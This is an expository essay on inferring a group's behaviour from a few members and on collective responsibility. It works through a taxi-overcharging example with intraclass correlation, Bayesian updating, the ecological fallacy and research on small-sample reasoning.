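# Generalising from a few people to a group, and from one person's act to group responsibility

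## What is inferred when one person's act is laid to a group

People learn about most groups by meeting a few of their members. They use how those few behaved to judge the rest of a profession, a nation or a company's staff. Sometimes they also hold the whole group responsible for what one member did. The first inference is a question for psychology and statistics and the second is one for moral philosophy, but in daily life people often make both at once.

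People draw inferences about groups from little evidence. *Beyond evidence accumulation*, a 2025 psychology paper, surveys experiments in which adults and infants expected new members of a group to act like the members they had already watched. *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias*, from 2024, cites work in which people inferred a person's traits from one situation, and then the traits of everyone in that person's social group.

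In a hypothetical town, all 40 taxi drivers belong to one cooperative. A visitor rides from the station to a hotel, a trip that should cost €10, and the driver charges €30. The visitor finds out the proper fare that evening.

### Three questions about one ride

The visitor may want to know how many of the other 39 drivers overcharge, what to expect from the next driver tomorrow morning, or whether the cooperative is responsible for what happened and so owes an apology or €20. Someone who says "they're all crooks here and they ought to pay me back" has answered all three questions without noticing that they are different.

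The *group* is the set of people the conclusion is about, here the 40 drivers. The *sample* is the part of the group whose behaviour the visitor has observed, here one driver. A *generalisation* is a conclusion about the group drawn from the sample. The *base rate* is how common the behaviour is in the whole group. If six of the 40 drivers overcharge, the base rate is 15 per cent, whichever driver the visitor met.

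How many drivers overcharge and what to expect of the next one are both questions of fact that a complete record of every ride would settle, but they have different answers. The risk on the next ride depends on both how many drivers overcharge and how often each of them does it. Suppose that ten of the 40 overcharge, each on one ride in fifty. If the visitor is equally likely to get any driver, the risk is 10/40 × 1/50, or 0.5 per cent. If instead only two drivers overcharge, but do it on every ride, the risk is 2/40, or 5 per cent, which is ten times as high even though fewer drivers are dishonest.

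In 2010 New York City's taxi regulator searched electronic trip records for drivers who had switched the meter to the out-of-town rate, double the ordinary one, on trips inside the city. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Taxi and Limousine Commission Releases Rate Code 4 Overcharge Review Findings* (2010), 21,819 drivers had overcharged at least once. That was about 45 per cent of the city's 48,300 licensed drivers, a total given in Consumerist's *NYC Taxis Caught Overcharging By $8.3 Million* (2010). Yet only 286,000 of 361 million trips were overcharged, fewer than one in a thousand. Of the offenders, 13,315 had done it only once or twice, while 88 had done it at least 500 times each. A passenger who inferred from the share of drivers who had overcharged that the next ride had about an even chance of an overcharge would have overestimated the risk by a factor of several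 hundred.

A good forecast can also leave the number of offenders open. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2011), the economists Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent passengers across Athens in threes, a minute or two apart, from the same starting point to the same destination, each with a hidden satellite logger that recorded the route. One named the destination in Greek, one added in Greek that he did not know the city, and one said the same in English. The finished experiment covered 348 rides. Balafoutas (2013), in *Don't get taken for a ride*, reports that drivers overcharged about one "foreigner" in five and about one Greek speaker in twenty, and that most drivers charged the correct fare. A foreign visitor to Athens can use these rates to estimate the risk of being overcharged on the next ride well, but not to work out how many drivers cheat. The rate for foreigners would be the same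 if one driver in five overcharged every foreigner or if every driver overcharged one foreigner in five.

Whether the cooperative is responsible for the €20 is a moral question, and counting the drivers who overcharge can't settle it. If all 39 other drivers also overcharge, independently and without the others' knowledge, each is responsible for their own overcharging, but none of them had any part in this fare. Even if no other driver has ever overcharged anyone, the visitor has a good claim against the cooperative if its office kept sending this driver out despite eleven complaints from passengers.

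The moral question still depends on facts, but mostly on different ones: what the other drivers knew, what they could have stopped, and what the cooperative had promised its passengers. Philosophers disagree about which of these make a group responsible. A high count can be indirect evidence of such facts. If 35 out of 40 drivers use the same trick, it is hard to believe that the office never heard of it. But then the visitor's case against the cooperative rests on what the office knew, and the count is only a reason for thinking that it knew.

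Officials separate how common an offence is from who is responsible for it more often than angry passengers do. In Zagreb in 2025 a driver charged a tourist from New Zealand €1,506 for a ride worth a few euros. Croatia Week's *Tourist charged €1,506 for Zagreb taxi ride refunded* quotes the tourism minister, Tonči Glavina, as saying that such behaviour "casts a shadow over the work of tens of thousands of people". He plainly took those people to be honest. Yet he called on the professional associations to help stop such cases, and said that the national and city tourist boards, whose staff had not overcharged anyone, would look for ways to make amends. This could be an acceptance of responsibility or concern for the country's reputation, and knowing how many Zagreb drivers are dishonest would not settle which. New York's regulator faced thousands of offenders but still acted against drivers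 individually. It sought to revoke the licences of those with 50 or more overcharges and let those with 10 to 49 choose between giving up the licence and paying a fine.

### Some do, many do, more than elsewhere, all do

A generalisation can be weak or strong, and "the drivers here overcharge" may stand for any of several claims that need quite different evidence.

It takes little evidence to show that *some* drivers overcharge. One proven case shows that at least one driver does, and a second case with a different driver justifies the plural. No number of honest rides refutes the claim. But each case has to be proved carefully. The New York regulator's first search found some 35,000 drivers who had used the out-of-town rate inside the city. Yassky (2010), then the commission's head, warned the city council in *Testimony for the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission* that this figure mixed deliberate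 overcharging with honest error. Nearly 14,000 drivers dropped off the list once analysts screened out trips on which a driver had pressed the wrong button without raising the fare.

Saying that *many* drivers overcharge is a claim about a share, so it takes two numbers, how many drivers overcharged and how many were checked. A visitor who has heard ten stories of overcharging has, at best, the first. The visitor needs a sample drawn from across the 40 drivers that counts honest rides as well as bad ones. It also helps to decide beforehand what share would be "many", since ten out of 40 may seem a lot to a passenger and few to a driver defending the trade. *Most* needs the same kind of sample, but its threshold is clear. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) lists a more modest conclusion beside "all" and "most", which is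 that a few cases may justify giving up the belief that most members do *not* behave this way. A visitor who arrived certain that taxi drivers in small towns are honest could drop that certainty without yet forming a new belief about them.

To claim that drivers here overcharge *more than elsewhere*, the visitor needs a second group, such as the drivers of the next town, and a base rate for each group, measured in the same way with the same kind of passenger. The claim can be true even if few drivers overcharge. If 5 per cent overcharge here and 1 per cent there, the rate here is five times as high, but 95 per cent of drivers here do not overcharge. The Athens experiment was careful, but it cannot support the claim that drivers in Athens are worse than others, because the economists took no rides in another city. This claim is easily confused with "most do" because people express both in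 the same words. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, a 2025 psychology paper, suggests that people might accept "Germans eat sauerkraut" because Germans eat more of it than others do, but reject "Germans are right-handed", which is true of most Germans, because it is equally true of everyone else.

*All* is the easiest claim to refute, since one honest driver is enough. If there were 40 drivers, the visitor could in principle ride with each one, though a single honest ride would not prove that a driver never cheats. Nobody could ride in all 14,000 taxis in Athens. Anyone who says "all" about a large group has therefore gone far beyond the cases they have seen, yet people say "all" about some things after a single case and are right.

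### Mill's question and Hume's eggs

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked in *A System of Logic* (1843) why a single instance is sometimes "sufficient for a complete induction", while in other cases countless agreeing instances go "such a very little way". When a chemist announces the properties of a newly discovered substance, Mill observed, we expect every other specimen to have them, on the strength of one experiment. If we hesitate, it is because we doubt that the chemist did the experiment properly, not because we want a hundred more. But even if every crow ever reported was black, one trustworthy witness who had caught a grey one in an unexplored region would outweigh all those reports. Europeans had also been sure that all swans were white, and they were wrong. Mill wrote that whoever could answer his question had solved the problem of induction, by which he meant the inference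 from some observed instances to all that resemble them in the respects that matter.

He did say that we can infer "all" from a run of cases without an exception only if we have reason to believe we would have heard of any exceptions. The Europeans who concluded that all swans are white had no such reason, since they had not been everywhere that swans live. A visitor who knows of no honest driver after two days in town has no such reason either.

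The Scottish philosopher David Hume had considered a related puzzle in 1748. "Nothing so like as eggs", he wrote, yet no one expects all eggs to taste the same because they look alike. People rely on such an expectation only after a long run of uniform cases. Hume found this very strange, because the hundredth case is no different from the first, so if people reached the conclusion by reasoning, they should have been able to reach it from one case. He thought that repetition instead builds a habit of expecting. Hume wanted to know why the number of cases matters at all, whereas Mill asked why the number people need varies so widely from one subject to another. Hume himself mentions that one case can be enough, since a child who has burned a hand at one candle keeps away from every candle.

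Nisbett and colleagues quote both philosophers and attribute much of the answer to Mill's question to variability, or how much the members of a class differ in the property in question. If the cooperative had fitted all 40 cars with the same faulty meter, the visitor's one ride would be about as good a basis for generalising as the chemist's one experiment. If the driver simply named a price, the ride would be a poor basis, as in the example of the eggs.

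### Two opposite mistakes

A visitor can conclude too much from the ride or fail to learn from good evidence, and either mistake costs money. Suppose a private car costs €5 more than the proper taxi fare, and a driver who overcharges takes €20 extra. The car is then worth the extra €5 only if the risk of being overcharged on each taxi ride is above 5/20, or 25 per cent.

If the visitor's driver is the only dishonest one of the town's 40 and overcharges every time, the risk on a random ride is one in 40 and the average loss is 50 cents. A visitor who has decided that all the drivers are crooks pays €5 a ride to avoid that loss. If instead 24 of the 40 drivers overcharge every visitor, and the visitor has evidence of this from the hotel clerk, the guidebook and two more rides, a visitor who still puts everything down to bad luck loses an average of €12 a ride to save €5. At the Athens rate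 for foreigners, one in five, the average loss would be €4, so the taxi would still be slightly the better choice.

The losses also fall on different people. When the visitor concludes too much, the 39 other drivers lose too, through missed fares and whatever the visitor tells other people. In *Trust over repeated interactions*, a 2026 experiment in which players decided how far to trust a partner, members of the ethnic majority generalised more from partners of another ethnic group than from partners of their own. If that holds outside the laboratory, people in a minority lose out more often because of what one of them did. When the visitor fails to learn, the visitor bears the loss, and so do the next passengers if nobody complains.

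One person can make both mistakes at once, giving too much weight to their own brief experience and too little to everybody else's. Nisbett and colleagues admit that one of them long believed that people greatly exaggerated the rain in England, after spending ten days in London when it only drizzled twice.

One case can be a good reason for the visitor to look further without being a good reason to conclude anything about the drivers. In an example from Yassky's testimony, a New York passenger noticed in July 2009 that the fare was rising too fast and complained. An investigator pulled the record of that trip, found the out-of-town rate on a ride inside the city, and then checked the same driver's other trips. The regulator estimated that he had overcharged passengers by more than $40,000 in six months. He lost his licence, and the regulator later searched two years of records for other drivers.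 No one had to decide from one ride what New York's drivers were like. The visitor can make simpler checks, such as following the route on a phone, as Balafoutas recommends, or asking the hotel what the fare should be. These precautions are worth taking whatever the other 39 are like.

### The order of the steps

A visitor who wants to get from the bad ride to a sound view of the drivers has to reason in a certain order, because most steps use the result of the one before. The visitor first works out how much a single case can show, and then how alike the drivers are, which determines how many cases are enough. Both steps assume that the cases reached the visitor without distortion, so the next step is to check where they came from, such as a chance meeting, a friend's story or the newspaper. The visitor then has to choose the group, since the same man is a member of the cooperative, a taxi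 driver and a native of the country, and state the conclusion no more strongly than the evidence allows. Later rides, good and bad, should then change the view by the right amount.

It is worth working out whether the cooperative is responsible only when the facts are in that state, and it then helps to know why people blame a whole group before they have worked anything out. Whether to punish or boycott the cooperative comes last, because a particular sanction may be wrong even if the group is responsible.

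## Working out how much one case can show

Mill compared the mistaken belief that all swans are white with the sound belief that all people's heads grow above their shoulders. He noted that the testimony about swans was, if anything, more unanimous, since the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported people whose heads grew lower down. Most people would reply that a bird's colour is more likely to vary than the position of a person's main organs. Mill agreed, but thought that explaining why they are right would take a deeper theory of induction than the usual one.

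One blue bird shows much less about its species than one experiment shows about a chemical element. Nisbett and colleagues attribute this difference to variability, because blueness may or may not vary within an animal species. They cite Thagard and Nisbett's *Variability and confirmation* (1982).

A visitor can calculate this from two numbers. The first is *m*, the average base rate in groups of the same kind, which here is the share of overchargers in an average taxi cooperative. The second is the *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), which measures how strongly one member's behaviour predicts another's.

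### What ρ measures

To keep the sums simple, assume that each driver either overcharges every visitor or never does. Imagine three countries where each city has thousands of drivers and 5 per cent of all drivers overcharge. In Country A, 5 per cent of the drivers in every city overcharge. In Country B, every driver overcharges in one city out of twenty, and nobody does elsewhere. In Country C, nobody overcharges in half the cities, and 10 per cent of drivers do in the other half.

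One overcharger in Country A shows nothing new about his city, and one in Country B shows everything about it. Country C lies in between, and ρ measures where. Count an overcharger as 1 and an honest driver as 0. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is then m(1 − m) over all drivers, or 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. In Country C each city's share is five percentage points from the average, so the variance of the shares is 0.05², or 0.0025. The intraclass correlation is the second variance divided by the first:

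ρ = variance of the groups' shares ÷ m(1 − m)

In Country C, ρ is 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.053, so about 5 per cent of the variation among drivers is between cities and the other 95 per cent is between drivers in the same city. In Country A ρ is 0, and in Country B it is 1.

The same ratio is also the correlation between two drivers from the same city. If we pick a city at random and then two of its drivers, the chance that both overcharge is p², where p is the share of the city's drivers who overcharge. Averaged over all cities, this chance is m² plus the variance of p. It would be just m² if knowing whether one driver overcharges didn't help us guess whether the other does. The difference, which statisticians call the covariance, is therefore the variance of p. Dividing it by the variance for a single driver, m(1 − m), gives the correlation, which is ρ.

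### The rule for one case and for several

The rule for one case follows directly. The chance that two drivers from the same city both overcharge is m² + ρm(1 − m). Dividing by m, the chance that the first one does, gives the chance that the second does too, once the first has:

m + ρ(1 − m)

This is also the share of overchargers to expect in the group after one randomly met member turns out to overcharge. The estimate starts at m, and one case moves it a fraction ρ of the remaining distance to 100 per cent, which is 1 − m. The formula gives the right answer for country C, where a driver who overcharges must come from a city where 10 per cent do: 0.05 + 0.053 × 0.95 = 0.10. The derivation doesn't depend on how the shares are spread over the cities, so the rule holds for any pattern.

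For several cases the pattern matters, and the usual choice is the *beta distribution*, a family of curves over the shares from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), which must equal m. Its variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), so ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

The beta distribution is popular because it makes revising an estimate a matter of counting. The curve is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and the chance of finding s overchargers among n drivers is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). Their product is another beta curve, with a + s in place of a and b + n − s in place of b. The expected share is then (a + s)/(a + b + n). If all n drivers overcharged, s equals n, and writing a and b in terms of m and ρ gives

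m + [nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)] × (1 − m)

which is the rule for one case with a larger fraction in place of ρ.

The sum a + b, which equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, is the weight of the visitor's starting estimate, measured in drivers. When ρ is 0.05, the sum is 19, as if the visitor had already met 19 drivers and about one of them had overcharged. When ρ is 0.83, it is about a fifth of a driver, so one real driver easily outweighs the starting estimate. The table gives the expected share of overchargers when m is 5 per cent and every driver met so far has overcharged.

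| Drivers met | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.30 | ρ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 3 | 18% | 58% | 94% |
| 20 | 54% | 90% | 99% |

Meeting one overcharger at ρ = 0.83 raises the estimate more than meeting twenty at ρ = 0.05. The town's cooperative has only 40 drivers, so the estimates apply only to drivers the visitor has not met. At ρ = 0.05, a visitor who has met twenty overchargers knows that at least half the drivers overcharge, and expects 54 per cent of the other twenty to do so.

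If the behaviour is rare, with m at one in a thousand, and ρ is still 0.05, one case raises the estimate to about 5 per cent. That is fifty times the starting figure, but about 95 per cent of members still don't do it. People who stress that the risk has multiplied and people who stress that nearly everyone is innocent can therefore both be right. But a ρ of 0.05 is a strong assumption for something so rare, because it requires the shares of different groups to have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, seven times the average share.

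The beta distribution can also mislead. In Country C no city has a share of overchargers above 10 per cent, so no number of cases could justify a higher estimate. The beta curve with the same m and ρ puts some weight on every share between 0 and 100 per cent, so it gives 19 per cent after three overchargers. It also puts no weight on exactly 100 per cent, so with enough cases the estimate can get as close to "all" as one likes but never reach it. The beta distribution therefore suits claims about "many" or "most" better than the chemist's "all".

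### Shared causes and private ones

Behaviour has a high ρ when something acts on all members of a group and differs from group to group, as rules, equipment, training and orders do. A bank clerk who refuses to open an account without two proofs of address is probably following the bank's rule, so the next clerk will refuse too. If a cooperative gives all its drivers the same printed tariff card, one driver's card shows what the other 39 charge from the station. Temperament usually has a low ρ, because most large employers have staff of every degree of patience and honesty.

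Both halves of the condition matter. If every taxi meter in the country had the same fault, the members of each cooperative would be perfectly alike. But m would already be 100 per cent, so the ride would show nothing about this cooperative in particular.

ρ is a property of one kind of behaviour in one kind of group, so the same person can be excellent evidence about some things and poor evidence about others. Suppose the driver charged the €30 on his card and swore at a cyclist on the way. The visitor can be fairly sure that the other drivers charge €30 too, and should conclude almost nothing about how they talk to cyclists.

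Often the visitor can't tell whether the drivers share a cause or each acts alone. Suppose there is one chance in ten that they share a cause, such as an instruction from the office, which would make ρ 0.83, and nine in ten that each acts alone, which would make it 0.05. Suppose also that m is 5 per cent either way. Then meeting one overcharger doesn't help the visitor tell the two cases apart, because it was equally likely in both. The visitor uses the weighted average of the two values, 0.128, and the rule gives an estimate of 17 per cent. Nearly all of the increase over the 10 per cent in the table comes from the possibility of a shared cause, which is unlikely.

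A second overcharger does help to show whether the drivers share a cause. Meeting one is 8.6 times as likely if they do, so the chance of a shared cause rises from 10 to 49 per cent and the estimate rises to 52 per cent. After a third, the estimate is 83 per cent. The same three rides justified an estimate of only 18 per cent when ρ was known to be 0.05, because they were then evidence only of how many drivers overcharge, not of whether they share a cause. The calculation assumes that the visitor met the three at random and not, say, at a taxi rank where three friends wait together.

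Asking about the cause may therefore be quicker than taking more taxis. If the hotel clerk knows that the office sets the station fare, the visitor can use the high value of ρ at once. If the driver chose the price, the low value is more plausible.

### Learning from earlier groups

A visitor who can't find out the cause can look at how alike the members of other groups have been. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) begins with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one black marble from another bag in the stack. They now have good reason to think that all the marbles in that bag are black. Goodman called the belief that each bag in the stack is uniform in colour an *overhypothesis*.

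Kemp and colleagues built a computer model that estimates both the share in each group and how much members vary within groups of that kind. Their measure of the variation, α, corresponds to a + b above, so ρ equals 1/(1 + α). They gave the model 20 members from each of 20 invented tribes. In half the tribes everyone had brown skin, and in the other half everyone had white skin. They then gave it one brown-skinned member of a new tribe, and its mean estimate of the share of brown-skinned people there was 99 per cent. A version that could not learn about variation, because m and ρ were both fixed at a half, gave 75 per cent, which matches the rule for one case at those values.

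A quarter of the same tribes had an obesity rate of 10 per cent, and the others had rates of 20, 30 or 40 per cent. The variance formula gives a ρ of about 0.07 for these rates, so one obese member of a new tribe should raise the estimate only from 25 to 30 per cent. With the beta distribution, it takes eight obese members, and no others, to bring the estimate above one half. The model likewise needed many cases before it predicted that most of a tribe was obese. The same person could thus show nearly everything about the tribe's skin colour but very little about its weight. These simulations used unusually tidy data, and most real groups are mixed.

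They also suggest which kinds of experience are most useful. Kemp and colleagues gave a model 64 marbles, drawn evenly from different numbers of bags, where each bag was all black or all white. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the model made fairly confident predictions about those two bags but not about bags in general. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about variation within bags, because a single marble can't show whether its bag is uniform. It learned the most from two marbles from each of 32 bags.

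Someone who wants to know whether drivers in the same town tend to be alike would need to take two taxis in each of many towns. If 5 per cent of all drivers overcharge and a consumer organisation takes two rides in each of 400 towns, it should find about one town where both drivers overcharge if ρ is 0, about two if ρ is 0.05 and about 17 if ρ is 0.83. That many rides would reveal a strong common cause but could hardly distinguish a weak one from none.

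Small children can learn in this way. Kemp and colleagues describe an experiment that taught 17-month-olds the names of four new kinds of object, using two examples of each that had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. After eight weeks the children saw an object of a kind that was new to them and had to choose which of three others belonged with it. They picked the one with the same shape 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent when the researchers repeated the experiment. Children don't normally do this even at 19 months. Children who had the same training without the names did not extend the lesson to new kinds, although the model predicts they should have. Kemp and colleagues suggest that these children may not have realised which objects belonged together. If that is right, the lesson depends on knowing who is in which group.

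How much one case can show also depends on whether the new group is of the same kind as the old ones. Kemp and colleagues extended their model to sort groups into kinds and estimate the variation separately for each kind. Given two examples from each of four groups, and without being told how many kinds there were, the model inferred that solid objects with the same name share a shape and that substances with the same name share a material. Likewise, a traveller who has met uniformly honest drivers in 20 inland towns should hesitate to expect the same in a cruise port, which may be a different kind of town.

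### How much variation lies between real groups

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, compared what people in different countries said was important to them. They used three sets of surveys, which covered 67, 19 and 62 countries and had more than 40,000 respondents each. They found more consensus than disagreement on value priorities across countries, and concluded that the evidence refutes strong claims about how much culture determines. If countries differ little in their average priorities while people within each country differ a good deal, ρ for values is low, and one foreigner's ambitions are poor evidence of what sets their country apart. But these questionnaire answers can't be used to estimate ρ for overcharging, which depends on tariffs, inspections and how often drivers meet tourists. These may differ sharply between countries whose people hold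 similar values.

The 1930 United States census allows an exact calculation of how much of the variation in illiteracy, rather than in a stated value, lies between groups. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, by the sociologist W. S. Robinson (1950), gives the census counts of people aged ten and over who could not read and write. Among Black Americans, whose schools were mostly segregated and badly funded, 16.3 per cent were illiterate, against 2.7 per cent of white Americans. The correlation between race and illiteracy over all individuals was 0.203. With two groups and a yes-or-no trait, the square of this correlation is exactly the share of variation between the groups, here about 4 per cent.

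A sixfold difference in rates thus gave a ρ of only 0.04, because most people in both groups could read. By the rule for one case, someone who learned that an American of unknown race was illiterate should have raised the expected rate for that person's racial group from 4 to 8 per cent. Place of birth explained even less. Foreign-born residents were about three times as likely to be illiterate as native-born residents, at 9.9 against 3.1 per cent, but the difference between the two groups accounted for only 1.4 per cent of the variation.

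### Why group averages are a poor guide to individuals

Published figures often compare groups by their averages. A newspaper might report that overcharging is more common in towns where more taxi drivers are newcomers, and readers may conclude that the newcomers overcharge. Suppose a port and an inland town have 40 drivers each. The port has 20 newcomers, two of whom overcharge, and 20 locals, ten of whom do. The inland town has five newcomers, none of whom overcharges, and 35 locals, four of whom do.

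The port has more newcomers than the other town and three times the rate of overcharging, 30 per cent against 10. Yet in both towns locals overcharge more often than newcomers, and the combined rates are 25 per cent for locals and 8 per cent for newcomers. Social scientists call the mistake of inferring individual behaviour from group averages the *ecological fallacy*.

Robinson found the same thing in the census. The correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203 among individuals. It rose to 0.773 when he compared the percentages of Black and illiterate residents across the 48 states, and to 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine large regions. For foreign birth and illiteracy, even the sign changed. Foreign-born residents were more often illiterate, giving a correlation of 0.118 among individuals, but the correlation was −0.526 among states and −0.619 among regions. According to R-bloggers'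 *Open data and ecological fallacy*, this happened because immigrants tended to live in states where native-born residents were relatively literate.

The percentages for a state fix how many people there are foreign-born and how many are illiterate, Robinson explained, but not how many are both, and many different numbers fit the same percentages. He also derived the exact relation between the correlations, and it depends on the same between-group shares as the rule for one case. Write ρ₁ and ρ₂ for the shares of the variation in foreign birth and in illiteracy that lie between areas. Rearranged, his formula is

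correlation between individuals = √(ρ₁ρ₂) × (correlation between area averages) + √((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂)) × (correlation within areas)

If both shares are 0.05, the correlation between area averages has a weight of 0.05 and the correlation within areas has a weight of 0.95. If the first is −0.6 and the second is 0.15, the correlation between individuals is about 0.11, close to what Robinson found for foreign birth. So when ρ is low, you can learn little about the cooperative from a single driver, or about single drivers from the averages of many cooperatives.

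Robinson concluded that researchers can't validly use correlations between areas in place of correlations between individuals. He expected the area correlations to be too large almost every time, because all the evidence he knew suggested that two traits are no more closely related within an area than in the whole population. His own figures for foreign birth are an exception. By his formula, a correlation of −0.619 between regions and 0.118 between individuals requires a correlation within regions higher than 0.118. His warning still holds, since the regional correlation had the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

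Researchers at Harvard's school of public health later reanalysed Robinson's data. According to Harvard Medical School, they did not dispute his calculations but warned against the opposite mistake of relying on individual data alone. A cause that acts on a whole area, such as how a state funds its schools, is easiest to see by comparing areas. In the taxi example, the figures for the two towns are a good reason to ask what is different about the port, but they are not evidence against newcomers.

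## Judging how alike the members are and how many cases are enough

Under the rule for several cases, the visitor's conclusion should depend on how many drivers have overcharged and on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how alike the drivers of one cooperative are. The visitor can count the drivers but has to guess ρ, and most people make that guess without noticing.

### A metal, a bird and a tribe

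Nisbett and colleagues tested such guesses on 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan, 85 per cent of whom had never taken a statistics course in college. The students imagined exploring a little-known Pacific island, where they came across a bird called the shreeble, a tribe called the Barratos and a rare element called floridium. Some students read about one specimen of each, some about three and some about twenty, and in each case all the specimens shared the trait in question. The students then estimated what percentage of all the shreebles, Barratos men or floridium samples on the island had the trait, and wrote down their reasons.

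Even after a single specimen, the students' most common answer was 100 per cent for three traits: floridium conducting electricity, floridium burning with a green flame, and Barratos men being brown. They were more cautious about the other three traits after twenty specimens than about these after one, and the reasons they gave explain the difference.

| Trait | Students who called the group uniform | Students who said it varies | Average estimate, all sample sizes |
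|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 8 | 94% |
| Floridium burns green | 31 | 6 | 94% |
| Barratos men are brown | 31 | 8 | 94% |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 8 | 19 | 84% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 22 | 81% |
| Barratos men are obese | 5 | 31 | 58% |

Floridium is an element, so every sample consists of the same kind of atom, and one sample is enough to generalise from, as it was for Mill's chemist. A man's weight depends on his age, appetite and parents, which differ from one tribesman to the next. Twenty obese men therefore show that obesity is common in the tribe, but not that everyone is obese. The students did not know the term ρ, but they treated the metal as having a high ρ and the tribe's weight as having a low one.

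The students also paid attention to the number of specimens mainly where it matters. A larger sample clearly raised their estimates for obesity. It raised them a little for the colour of shreebles, though that could be chance, and hardly at all for the metal. Ten students complained that a sample was too small to judge from, nine of them about a trait that most students thought variable.

Nobody can check the students' estimates, because the island does not exist, but they may have been too high. The tribes that Kemp and colleagues invented for their model had an average obesity rate of 25 per cent and a ρ of about 0.07. For a new tribe of that kind, the rule gives 30 per cent after one obese man, 38 after three and 69 after twenty. These figures average 46 per cent, while the students' estimates averaged 58. The students knew which traits called for caution, but they may not have known how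 much caution to use.

Many people seem to have some sense that sample size matters. Nisbett and colleagues point out that it sounds sensible for a grandparent to be puzzled that all nine of their grandchildren are boys, but odd if there are only three grandchildren. (The chances are about 1 in 512 and 1 in 8.) The psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder found that children acquire this sense at about seven. When a hidden magnet kept stopping a spinning pointer at the same colour, younger children saw nothing strange in it, and one explained that the pointer had got tired. When asked whether the pointer would reach every colour, a ten-year-old said it depended on how long they spun it.

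### The law of small numbers

Even academic psychologists trained in statistics misjudged small samples in a 1971 survey by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one question, an experiment with 15 participants gives a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, with a test statistic *t* of 2.46. A repeat with 15 new participants points the same way but falls short of significance, with a *t* of 1.70. Most of the psychologists said that the repeat had failed to replicate the original. Yet the two experiments together are better evidence than the original alone, since pooling them gives a *t* of about 2.9.

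Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people expect even a small sample to look like the population it comes from. They called this a belief in the *law of small numbers*, a play on the law of large numbers. That theorem says that the average of a random sample settles towards the population's average as the sample grows. Someone who believes in the law of small numbers is likely to expect a tail after a run of heads, to keep the sequence balanced, and to read too much into a small sample.

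The economist Matthew Rabin worked out in 2002 how this could happen. Suppose that three-quarters of the drivers overcharge in crooked towns and one-quarter in honest ones. Meeting two overchargers in a row is then nine times as likely in a crooked town as in an honest one (9/16 against 1/16). Rabin's believer reasons as if the drivers came from a small set with the same proportion of overchargers as the town, and did not return to the set after a ride. With a set of eight, the chance of two overchargers is 6/8 × 5/7 in a crooked town and 2/8 × 1/7 in an honest one, so the believer thinks that two in a row are 15 times as likely in a crooked town.

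The mistake would also distort the believer's estimate of ρ. Suppose that half the drivers in every town overcharge, and that a traveller takes two taxis in each of many towns. The two rides will match in half the towns, but the believer expects a match in only 43 per cent. The believer takes the extra matches as a sign that some towns have more honest drivers than others, and concludes that drivers in the same town are more alike than they are.

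Benjamin (2018) reviews several decades of experiments in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* and finds plenty of evidence for the expectation about coins. In two experiments that paid people for accurate answers, their average estimate of the chance of a head after nine heads was between 32 and 37 per cent. He finds very little evidence that people read too much into small samples. The survey of psychologists is weak support for that tendency, because the psychologist Michael Oakes later found the same mistake with larger samples. The mistake may come from a habit of treating any "significant" result as much more likely to reflect a real effect than it is. Across the experiments he reviews, Benjamin finds that people usually infer too little from evidence, even from small samples.

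The visitor who calls all the drivers crooks after one ride may still be wrong to do so. In a typical experiment of this kind, participants know exactly what the possible sources look like, for instance one bag with mostly red chips and another with mostly blue ones, so they never have to guess how alike the members of a group are. Someone who gives each case too little weight can still conclude too much about the drivers by assuming too high a ρ. Benjamin also finds that people give too little weight to what they knew beforehand, so a visitor may neglect how rare overcharging is elsewhere.

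### Two hospitals

People do seem to ignore sample size in some problems. In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky described two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked people which would have more days on which at least 60 per cent of the babies were boys. More than half said the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. In fact the small hospital should have about 110 such days a year and the large one about 42, because a few extra boys change the percentage much more among 15 babies than among 45. Researchers have repeated the result in several dozen studies.

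Kahneman and Tversky also asked three groups of people how often each share of boys would occur among 10, 100 or 1,000 babies. The groups gave the same answers. But ten babies include seven or more boys about 17 per cent of the time, while 1,000 babies will practically never include 700 or more. Benjamin, Don Moore and Matthew Rabin later found the same pattern with up to a million coin flips, even though they paid participants for accuracy.

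Part of the pattern comes from the answer sheet, which had 11 boxes, each for a range of outcomes. The psychologist Olson repeated the study in 1976 with 100 babies. When the lowest box covered up to five boys, people gave it 1 per cent. When it covered everything below 46 boys, they gave it 3 per cent, although the correct figure is 18. People seem to spread their percentages over whatever boxes they see, so identical answers for different sample sizes do not prove identical beliefs. But people also get the hospital question wrong, and it has no such boxes.

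Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer offered a more specific explanation in 1997. They suggested that when people are asked about the averages of many samples, they answer as if asked about the individuals within a single sample. Sedlmeier had asked some people to sketch the distribution of Israeli soldiers' heights, and others to sketch the distribution of average heights for groups of 20 or of 200 soldiers. The sketches all looked nearly the same, although averages vary much less than individual heights, and averages of 200 vary less than averages of 20.

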